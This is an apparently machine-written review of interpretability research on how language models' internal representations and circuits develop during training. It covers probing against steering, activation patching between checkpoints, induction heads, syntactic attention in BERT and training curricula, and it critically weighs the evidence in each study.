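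To detect these problems, Minder and colleagues took features that seemed to exist only in a chat model and measured how well each one's vector explained the activations of its base model. Many were present in both models. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, instead of penalising vector lengths, largely avoided the problem. Minder and colleagues tested one pair of Gemma models and no pretraining checkpoints, but Bayazit and colleagues' results could contain the same errors because they used the same standard loss.

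The crosscoder may have given some concepts two entries. In OLMo, for example, one detector for regular plural nouns is specific to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, and another with almost the same description is specific to the one at 33 billion. The model may instead have replaced one representation with another, and the descriptions aren't enough to tell which happened.

Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it also applies to each checkpoint separately, so it doesn't favour one shared feature over two separate ones either. They argue that splitting is rare because it wastes space in the dictionary, but a larger dictionary has more space to spare, and they did find more splitting there. Three of their features responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training. When they searched dictionaries with 6,144 to 98,304 features, almost every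 checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature active, but the total number of these features grew with dictionary size. The number of births and deaths for this concept therefore depended on the researchers' choice of dictionary size.

Longer vectors also went with lower error in probes trained to predict when each feature was active, with an average correlation of −0.867. This suggests that vector length does carry information about how readable a feature is. But the comparison used the smallest dictionary, where features are least likely to split.

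The same doubt applies to their agreement results. Two of the features that took turns as the most important mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb, one more accurately than the other. Ge and colleagues interpret the switch between them as the model replacing parts of its circuit. The two could also be a single feature that improved during training and that the dictionary lists twice. Repeating the analysis with smaller dictionaries, and comparing the two features' vectors around the time of the switch, would help distinguish these explanations.

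## Does information become readable before the model uses it?

Researchers have mostly used probes and interventions to track different properties in different models, so the resulting timelines can't be compared directly. To find out whether information becomes readable before the model uses it, they need both measurements for the same property at the same checkpoints. Xun took both measurements in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. One of the four families of tasks only contrasted two answer formats, while the others added distracting cues, a learned expectation that conflicts with the right answer, or related but wrong material.

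At each checkpoint, Xun measured:

- how well a linear probe could read the target property from the activations
- how well the model's own output reflected it, using the logit of the answer token minus the highest other logit (the margin)
- how much the margin changed after adding the probe's direction to the activation, an edit known as steering

The steering vector had length 1. For comparison, Xun added random vectors of the same length at the same site and calculated

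*z* = (effect of the probe's direction − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

A *z* between −2 and 2 counts as indistinguishable from a random edit. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on development data at every model size. The table shows the other two measurements for the three largest models.

| Model | Measurement | Step 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
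|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | AUROC of the output | 0.534 | 0.517 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| 2.8B | Steering *z* | −2.68 | −2.48 | −0.91 | 0.72 | −0.56 |
| 6.9B | AUROC of the output | 0.569 | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| 6.9B | Steering *z* | −1.88 | −0.55 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 12B | AUROC of the output | 0.524 | 0.512 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |
| 12B | Steering *z* | −0.12 | −2.43 | 2.49 | 1.04 | −0.56 |

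The models' own answers improved slowly, and steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun calls this pattern "lagged coupling", meaning that information becomes readable first, then shows up in the output, and only later, if at all, can researchers use it to control the answer.

Chance alone would put about two of the 48 values outside the range, and five were outside it. The one positive value among them, in the largest model at step 8,000, was back within the range by the next checkpoint. The four negative values all came at steps 1,000 and 2,000, where pushing the activation towards the right answer lowered that answer's margin. All twelve values at those two steps are negative, so the early effect is probably real. If so, the probe's direction did affect the output at the first checkpoints, but the effect was the opposite of the one intended.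 This doesn't fit the simple account that information has no effect until later.

Xun had registered the decision rules in advance, and both main tests were indeterminate. The first tested whether onset shifts with model size, and gave a slope of 0.24 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second tested whether each model changes in a consistent direction during training. Three sizes met the criterion and three didn't, so there was no majority, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model met it by only 5.8 × 10⁻¹². About a third of the individual series (66 of 191) ran in the opposite direction. Xun therefore presents the lag as a description of these models, not a law. Xun also reports that the probe led in all 11 "pattern-1" cases, but defines those as cases whose milestones came in the expected order, so the count adds little evidence.

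A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found smaller effects in the same direction. The rules allowed a verdict no stronger than "weak" for tests on fewer than three model sizes.

### What failed steering can show

An AUROC of 0.99 at the first checkpoint doesn't show that the model had learned anything. Templates repeat the same few words, and a probe may read the label directly from those words. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probe was almost as accurate on a random network as on a trained one. Xun's grid begins after about 2 billion tokens and includes no untrained model. If the probes would also have scored 0.99 at step 0, the information was readable before the model used it only because it was readable before training started.

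The edit may also have been too small. The largest average change in the margin anywhere on the grid was 0.016, enough to move a probability from 50% to 50.4%. Xun gives the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction, but not the activation's total length. If the 2,048 numbers in the one-billion-parameter model's activation had a typical size of 1, the activation's length would be about 45, and the edit's about 2% of that. Xun replies that the effects stayed flat at every strength tested. But a long enough vector in any direction will disrupt a model, so the flat curves suggest that none of the strengths was large.

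A small edit needn't hide a direction that the model reads, though. If the margin responds in proportion to the edit, adding a vector *a* changes it by *g · a*, where *g* is the margin's gradient, averaged over prompts. The effects of random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions then have a standard deviation of about ‖*g*‖/√*d*, which gives

*z* ≈ √*d* × cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the probe's direction and the gradient. The length of the edit cancels out. With 2,048 dimensions, a *z* of 2 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. On this approximation, the null results mean that the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction in which a small push changes the answer most. They are much weaker evidence about larger pushes, because later layers may respond only once an activation has moved as far as it does between real examples.

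A probe can classify every example correctly and still point in a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Suppose plural subjects have the activations (*h*₁, *h*₂) = (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and singular ones have (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The probe with the widest margin points along (1, −1). Suppose also that the model's later layers compute *h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂ and treat a positive result as plural. The sum is positive for both plural activations and negative for both singular ones, so the model also classifies all four correctly. Adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the sum by only 0.14, while adding one of the same length along (1, 0.8) raises it by 1.28.

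CausalGym is good evidence against any general claim that probe directions don't affect outputs. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, swaps along probe directions changed predictions far more than swaps along random directions. Those swaps also moved each activation as far as a real change of subject would. If the two classes in Xun's largest model sat at plus and minus the final typical size of 2.16, a swap would move an activation by 4.3, more than four times as far as the steering vector did. The tasks also differ, so the two sets of results are compatible.

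Xun's results are most informative where the model can do the task, because otherwise there may be no later computation for steering to affect. By the end of training, the output of the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.968, yet *z* was −0.56. The model was using some information about the property, but a small push along the probe's direction didn't affect that information.

The paper's explanation is that the activation along that direction grows greatly during training, while the effect of steering stays below about 0.11% of that activation. But this percentage is a change in logits divided by the size of an activation, so it falls as the activation grows, even if the model responds to the same edit exactly as before.

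### How much of an activation does a prediction need?

Another way to study use is to see how much of an activation a model can lose before its predictions change. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tried this in seven models, three of them from the Pythia family, at eight checkpoints each. They took the output of one MLP at a time and split it into between 257 and 1,025 components, using four standard methods. They then replaced the output with

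*ĥ* = *b* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is a component's direction, *u*ᵢ is its strength on the current input, and *b* is a constant. The mask weight *z*ᵢ runs from 0, which removes the component, to 1, which keeps it whole. The researchers chose the weights that made this total small:

loss + 0.001 Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The loss depended on what the mask had to preserve. The table gives medians. Replacing every activation with the average would give an activation error of 1. The change in predictions is a divergence measured relative to the model's original loss.

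| What the mask preserves | Mask weight kept | Activation error | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.009 |
| What a trained linear map can pass to the output layer | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.014 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.020 |

A model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with an MLP output that is hardly closer to the original than the average would be. This is good evidence that most of the variation in one MLP's output isn't needed for the next prediction. But the residual stream carries everything else past the edited MLP, so the result doesn't show that models use only 6.6% of what they represent. The share also ranged from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which divides its computation among only six layers.

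The gap between 6.6% and 73% depends partly on the penalty, which makes a component worth keeping fully only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.001. If removing an MLP's entire output raised the prediction loss by 0.05, for example, the penalty for keeping more than 50 components would always exceed the benefit, however the model used them. The reconstruction loss starts at about 1, so up to 1,000 components could be worth keeping. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that the two masks aren't matched for accuracy or size.

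The prediction mask also discards some of what the model uses. It leaves about 4.5 times as much activation error as the reconstruction mask but changes the predictions only about 2.2 times as much, so each unit of error has roughly half the effect. These are ratios of medians, and the relation may not be linear, but they suggest that much of the result comes from a single MLP having little effect on the predictions.

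Despite the paper's title, Bernas and colleagues don't estimate onset times or match components between checkpoints, so they can't tell whether a given component became readable before the model needed it. In the three Pythia models, the share of components needed for predictions rose by 25 to 32 percentage points between the first and last checkpoints. In the other four models, it changed by at most 3 points. Perhaps later layers in the Pythia models came to depend more on each MLP. Alternatively, the penalty may explain the rise, because more components are worth keeping if predictions become more confident and removing a component does more damage.

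### Patching between two versions of a model

After pretraining, developers turn a model into an assistant by training it on example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually on human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. Researchers can move activations between the models from before and after this post-training because both start from the same weights.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The study measured performance with *d′*, the distance between the scores for the two kinds of text in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative value means the scores tend to be reversed.

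On short chat messages, the probes had a median *d′* of 1.35. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 1.73, so the information was easy to read without a language model. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below, and post-training lowered their scores by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). In most conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so these scores mainly reflect small differences in how strongly it favoured that answer.

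To find out what had changed, Laubrock gave both versions the same prompt and replaced one version's activations at layer 16 with the other's, either at the text or at the question and answer cue that followed it. The table shows *d′* for textbook summaries.

| Model receiving the patch | No patch | Patch at the text | Patch after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
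| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

For OLMo 2, the ranges in the third column cover every layer tested, from 2 to 32. Swapping the activations within the text made almost no difference, while swapping the activations after the text transferred the whole change. Laubrock concludes that fine-tuning mainly changed how the model uses its representation of the text to produce an answer, rather than the representation itself.

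By layer 16, however, the later positions have already taken in information from the text, so a patch at the text may come too late. When the researcher patched lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations carried about a quarter to two-thirds of the change at several layers.

A second task gives a clearer exception. Probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", both before and after fine-tuning. The base models answered poorly, with a *d′* of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, and fine-tuning raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 reproduced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed the representation into a form that the base model's upper layers could already use, even though probe accuracy had been perfect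 before it.

### Hybrids that behave like neither parent

Patching between checkpoints creates a hybrid model that can behave in ways neither checkpoint does. Suppose one model computes *x* in a lower layer and multiplies it by 1 in an upper layer. Fine-tuning changes these to −*x* and −1. Both models output *x*, but a hybrid with the fine-tuned lower layer and the original upper layer outputs −*x*. A researcher might attribute that reversal to fine-tuning, although fine-tuning didn't change the model's output.

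Some of Laubrock's results look like this. Apertus had a *d′* of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it, but the base model fell to −0.42 when it received the fine-tuned model's activations after the text. Model stitching, which combines whole layers from the two models, also produced scores outside the range between the two original scores. The base model scored 0.73 with only its first layer taken from the fine-tuned model and −0.50 with its first eight.

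As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models and tested them on factual statements that fine-tuning had hardly affected. Every hybrid stayed within 0.08 of its parent models' range, so stitching doesn't disrupt judgments in general. But the models were well above chance on those statements and close to chance on authorship, where a slight disturbance can easily reorder the texts. Laubrock points out that a better control would be a near-chance task that fine-tuning hadn't affected.

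### Carrying in addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied the carry in addition, a property with a known role in the answer. In 27 + 35, for example, the units add up to 12, so a carry of 1 enters the tens column. Dalton compared OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after preference training and reinforcement learning.

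At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in the earlier model and 74% in the later one. Always guessing the more common value scored 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written working, probe accuracy had fallen to 57% and 61%. The carry was therefore only weakly readable at the end of the prompt, and barely readable at the later point.

Dalton also steered along these directions, but moved each activation to the average position of examples with the opposite carry instead of adding a vector of fixed length. This answers the objection that the edit was too small relative to the activations' natural range. The effect was still no larger than that of random directions, with differences of 0.004 and −0.002 nats. But each edit changed only one token at one layer, so it could have missed a carry spread over several tokens or layers.

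The next test patched activations between the two checkpoints. If the activations come from another model and another problem, the result could reflect the new carry or just the mixing of two models. Dalton therefore used a same-input control, a second patch with the other model's activations for the original problem:

carry effect = margin after the opposite-carry patch − margin after the same-input patch

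The margin here is the log probability of the digit that the opposite carry would produce, minus that of the original digit. Suppose it is −4 without a patch, −3.5 after the same-input patch and −3.2 after the opposite-carry patch. Mixing the models accounts for 0.5 of the rise, and changing the carry for the other 0.3. Laubrock couldn't subtract the effect of mixing in this way, because the patches in that study always used the same input and were used to measure the difference between the models.

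On 64 controlled problems, patching the last eight tokens before the relevant column had average effects of −0.006 and −0.016 nats within the two models, and never produced the complete predicted answer. On 15 pairs of problems from the models' natural working, patching at the same layer had effects of 0.21 to 0.38 nats in all four combinations of donor and recipient. An effect of 0.3 nats raises the odds of the predicted digit by about 35%. There was no sign that activations worked better in the model that produced them, so Dalton found no evidence that later training had changed how the model encodes carries. But this sample was small, and the larger test on controlled problems had failed.

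Written working may be part of the reason. If the model has already written "carry the 1", it can use that text when producing later tokens, and replacing a few activations won't remove the carry from the text. Dalton found that the earlier model's accuracy rose from 89% to 96% when it continued from the later model's working instead of its own.

### Teaching a model to use what it represents

Laubrock also tested the order of events directly, by training a model to use information that a probe could already read. All copies started from the base version of OLMo 2 7B and were trained on the same 20,000 conversations. Some were also trained on 1,994 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. The table shows the *d′* of the answers on two kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

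| Added judgments | Newspaper segments | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | −0.21 |

Training on two thousand correctly labelled examples was enough to make the model's answers on newspaper text accurate. Probes trained on the base model's representation of the text worked almost as well after this training, so the model had apparently learned to use information that was already there. Training on random labels didn't make the answers accurate, so practice with the question wasn't enough by itself.

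The worse result on chats helps to identify what the model had learned to use. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news articles ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a *d′* of −0.44. After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats correlated with that probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The answers correlated less strongly with the scores of classifiers that used only words (0.32) or strings of letters (0.43) from the same news articles. The answers therefore followed the base model's representation more closely than surface features of the text.

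This is better evidence than Xun's that information can become readable before the model uses it, because the training changed the model's use of the information and random labels ruled out a simple effect of practice. But it comes from fine-tuning one model, and pretraining may not follow the same order. The correlation also doesn't show that the trained model uses the probe's direction. When Laubrock compared the direction for news with the direction along which the chat answers varied, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, depending on how the two were estimated.

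## Do early changes in training cause later abilities?

When a mechanism forms shortly before a model gains an ability, the claim that the mechanism caused the ability can mean two things. It can mean that the mechanism produces the ability in the trained model, or that the model was able to learn the ability only because the mechanism had already formed. Either claim can be true without the other, and patching or ablating a component at one checkpoint tests only the first.

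| Kind of component | If researchers remove it after training | If they stop it from forming |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold that other components later replace | The ability survives | The ability never develops |
| Part whose job another component could have learned | The ability disappears | The ability develops anyway |

Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint shows when the model relied on the component, but not what the model would have learned without it. Even if the component appeared before the ability, a third change could have caused both. To test whether the early change caused the later ability, researchers have to change the training itself.

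### Induction heads

The best-known case concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most of this ability comes from attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. The mechanism has two steps:

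1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a position that records "Mrs" as the previous token. It finds "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the short period when induction heads formed. Individual predictions also changed in ways that fit how induction heads work. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

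The timing is better evidence for small models, which the researchers saved every 50 training steps. They had at most 15 snapshots of each large model, mostly taken each time the number of training steps doubled. The transition takes about one doubling, so any two changes in that period would seem to coincide. Olsson and colleagues also suggest a possible common cause. The models may have learned at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

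They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier to learn. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query with a key at each position, and they let each head mix in the previous position's key:

new key = *s* × (this token's key) + (1 − *s*) × (previous token's key)

The model learns a number *s*, between 0 and 1, that sets how much each token's attention key is mixed with the previous token's key. This mixing performs the first step of induction, so one layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is better causal evidence than timing alone, though the new keys could also help other mechanisms that depend on the previous token.

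Finally, they ablated heads and found that in small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
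| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |

### Is copying a step towards other abilities?

Later studies found that the answer depends on what counts as in-context learning. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy at predicting artificial sequences to chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head clearly hurt copying in three small models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage.

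"In-context learning" also often refers to working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task the examples illustrate. Because some heads do both jobs, the researchers ablated induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads reduced it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

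Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. At that point, the only evidence for this was the order in which the mechanisms appeared.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with less incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. They then compared the model with an ordinary one on 34 tasks whose answers a model can't simply copy, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

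| Measurement | Ordinary training | Repeats left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 80% on matching repeats | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, with no example sharing the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying (93.5%), so the choice of tokens mattered. The modified model learned the 34 tasks at about the same time as the ordinary one, and it still developed function-vector heads that it relied on. This is good evidence that these abilities don't require many induction heads to form suddenly.

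It is weaker evidence that they need no induction at all, since one strong head remained. A stricter version left out 52.5% of tokens and suppressed copying further. When no example shared the right answer, it still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two clearly differed. The modified model's lead in the last row doesn't show that induction gets in the way of learning, because the ordinary model may lose points by copying a wrong answer from the examples. The main comparison used one seed, though two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

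In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model an induction circuit. They first trained a 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words of English, then copied its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a model with otherwise random weights. After both models had trained on another 30 million words, the one with the transplant had 79% of the pretrained model's advantage over one that started from random weights. With six random heads in place of the circuit's heads, the figure was 37%.

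The transplanted weights might have carried other knowledge of English, so the researchers also wrote a circuit by hand, using measurements of the trained one but none of its weights. The handwritten circuit gave 102% of the advantage. An early mechanism can therefore cause better performance later in training.

But a model that can copy will predict repeated text better straight away, even if copying doesn't help it learn anything else. The advantage of English pretraining shrank as randomly initialised models formed their own induction heads, and was only about 1% after 300 million words. This suggests that the circuit helped mostly by letting the pretrained models copy earlier. Fittschen and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so we can't tell from their results whether other abilities also developed sooner.

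### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a structure that seems more likely to support later learning. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The researchers used the most specialised heads to guess which word each word depends on, and scored the guesses against a human-made parse. In all three seeds, the score rose abruptly, and soon afterwards BERT began to improve quickly on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical contrasts.

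To test whether the first change caused the second, they added a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* Σ *γ*(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive *λ* penalises attention between linked words, and a negative *λ* rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

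| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points, which is too little to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that such attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on BLiMP, so the suppressed model still made about 70% of the normal improvement over chance. The 7-point drop is also only about twice its standard error.

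Even so, this experiment is much more informative than the order of events. If some third change had caused both the attention pattern and the grammatical ability, blocking only the attention pattern should have left the grammatical ability intact. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, syntactic attention and grammatical ability weren't correlated, so observation alone would have suggested they were unrelated. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, and every ordinary run had enough. That would also explain why encouraging more of it didn't raise BLiMP accuracy.

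The penalty may have changed more than syntactic structure, though. Grammatically linked words are often close together and help to predict each other for reasons other than grammar. The suppressed model also got worse at prediction and at GLUE, so its lower BLiMP score could be part of a general decline. The encouraged model is some evidence against this, because its loss was even higher but its BLiMP score was normal. The penalty applies only to the largest attention weight between two words, so a model could reduce the penalty by spreading the same attention over several heads. A useful control would penalise attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart.

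Another problem is that suppressing the structure throughout training leaves the finished model without it, so researchers can't tell from the experiment whether BERT needed syntactic attention to learn grammar or needs it to apply grammar. Letting the structure form and suppressing it only after BLiMP accuracy had risen would help to separate these possibilities.

Suppressing syntactic attention temporarily better isolates the effect of early training, because every model trains on the same loss after the penalty ends. Ending the penalty at step 3,000 slightly improved predictions, although the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Ending it at around step 6,000, when the suppressed model was improving quickly by some other strategy, gave the worst results. With longer suppression, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur even after the penalty ended. What a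 model learns early can therefore affect which structures it forms later, at least over the 100,000 steps of this comparison.

### Changing the order of the training data

Researchers can also change what a model is trained on first. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. Each prompt gave four strings with answers, and within a prompt the answer was always the string's first symbol (copy-first) or always its last (copy-last). The model had to infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string. Some models were trained on both rules equally often throughout. Others started with 90% copy-last examples and moved steadily to an even mix.

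All 100 models with the uneven start learned both rules, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on an even mix. The researchers then ablated the second layer's attention in the models that had learned both.

| Training order | Copy-first accuracy after ablation | Copy-last accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix throughout | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Mostly copy-last at first | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The evenly trained models did about as well as random guessing between the first and last symbol. The others seem to have copied the last symbol every time, as if the rule they learned first had become a default that attention overrides when necessary. In activation patching, restoring the input to the second layer's attention keys recovered both rules in the evenly trained models. In the others, it mainly recovered copy-first, while copy-last depended more on the MLP.

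The difference also affected later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks, the evenly trained models began refusing the other task too, while the rest mostly didn't.

The groups differed in more than order. The models with the uneven start also saw more copy-last examples in total, because a steady move from 90% to 50% averages 70%. In a second experiment, on artificial sentences with rules about their content, both groups saw the same total amount of rule-breaking text, and the order still affected how strongly the models relied on first-layer attention to follow the rules. The first comparison also leaves out the 78 evenly trained models that failed, and the successful ones may not be typical. Both experiments used tiny models on artificial tasks, so they show that training order can shape a mechanism, but not how much it does in large language models.

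### Is a trained model's history needed to explain it?

Naomi Saphra, one of Chen's co-authors, argues that researchers who study only finished models can mistake leftovers from earlier in training for working parts. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) compares these leftovers to the human tailbone. A structure could also be a side effect of training that never had a use. Ablation doesn't always reveal that a structure has no use of its own, because the rest of the network may have adapted to its presence and break without it.

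Her best example, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), comes from image recognition. Some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, and look essential for recognising it. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better. Researchers could not have established this by studying only the finished network. The result shows that networks can learn the task without these neurons, but a network that has them may still use them.

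One argument for studying the final model is that its weights fully determine what it computes, however it was trained. Induction heads are the strongest example. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues could identify the algorithm from the weights, and they found no plausible alternative source of in-context learning. Fittschen and colleagues went further and built a working circuit from measurements of one trained model, without needing to know how the original had formed.

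Saphra accepts that some claims don't require training history, such as which neurons respond to a given property. History matters more for explaining why a model has one mechanism instead of another, and for predicting what a different training run would produce. In the curriculum experiment, patching the finished models was enough to find that they used different circuits, but only the controlled change in training could show where the difference came from.
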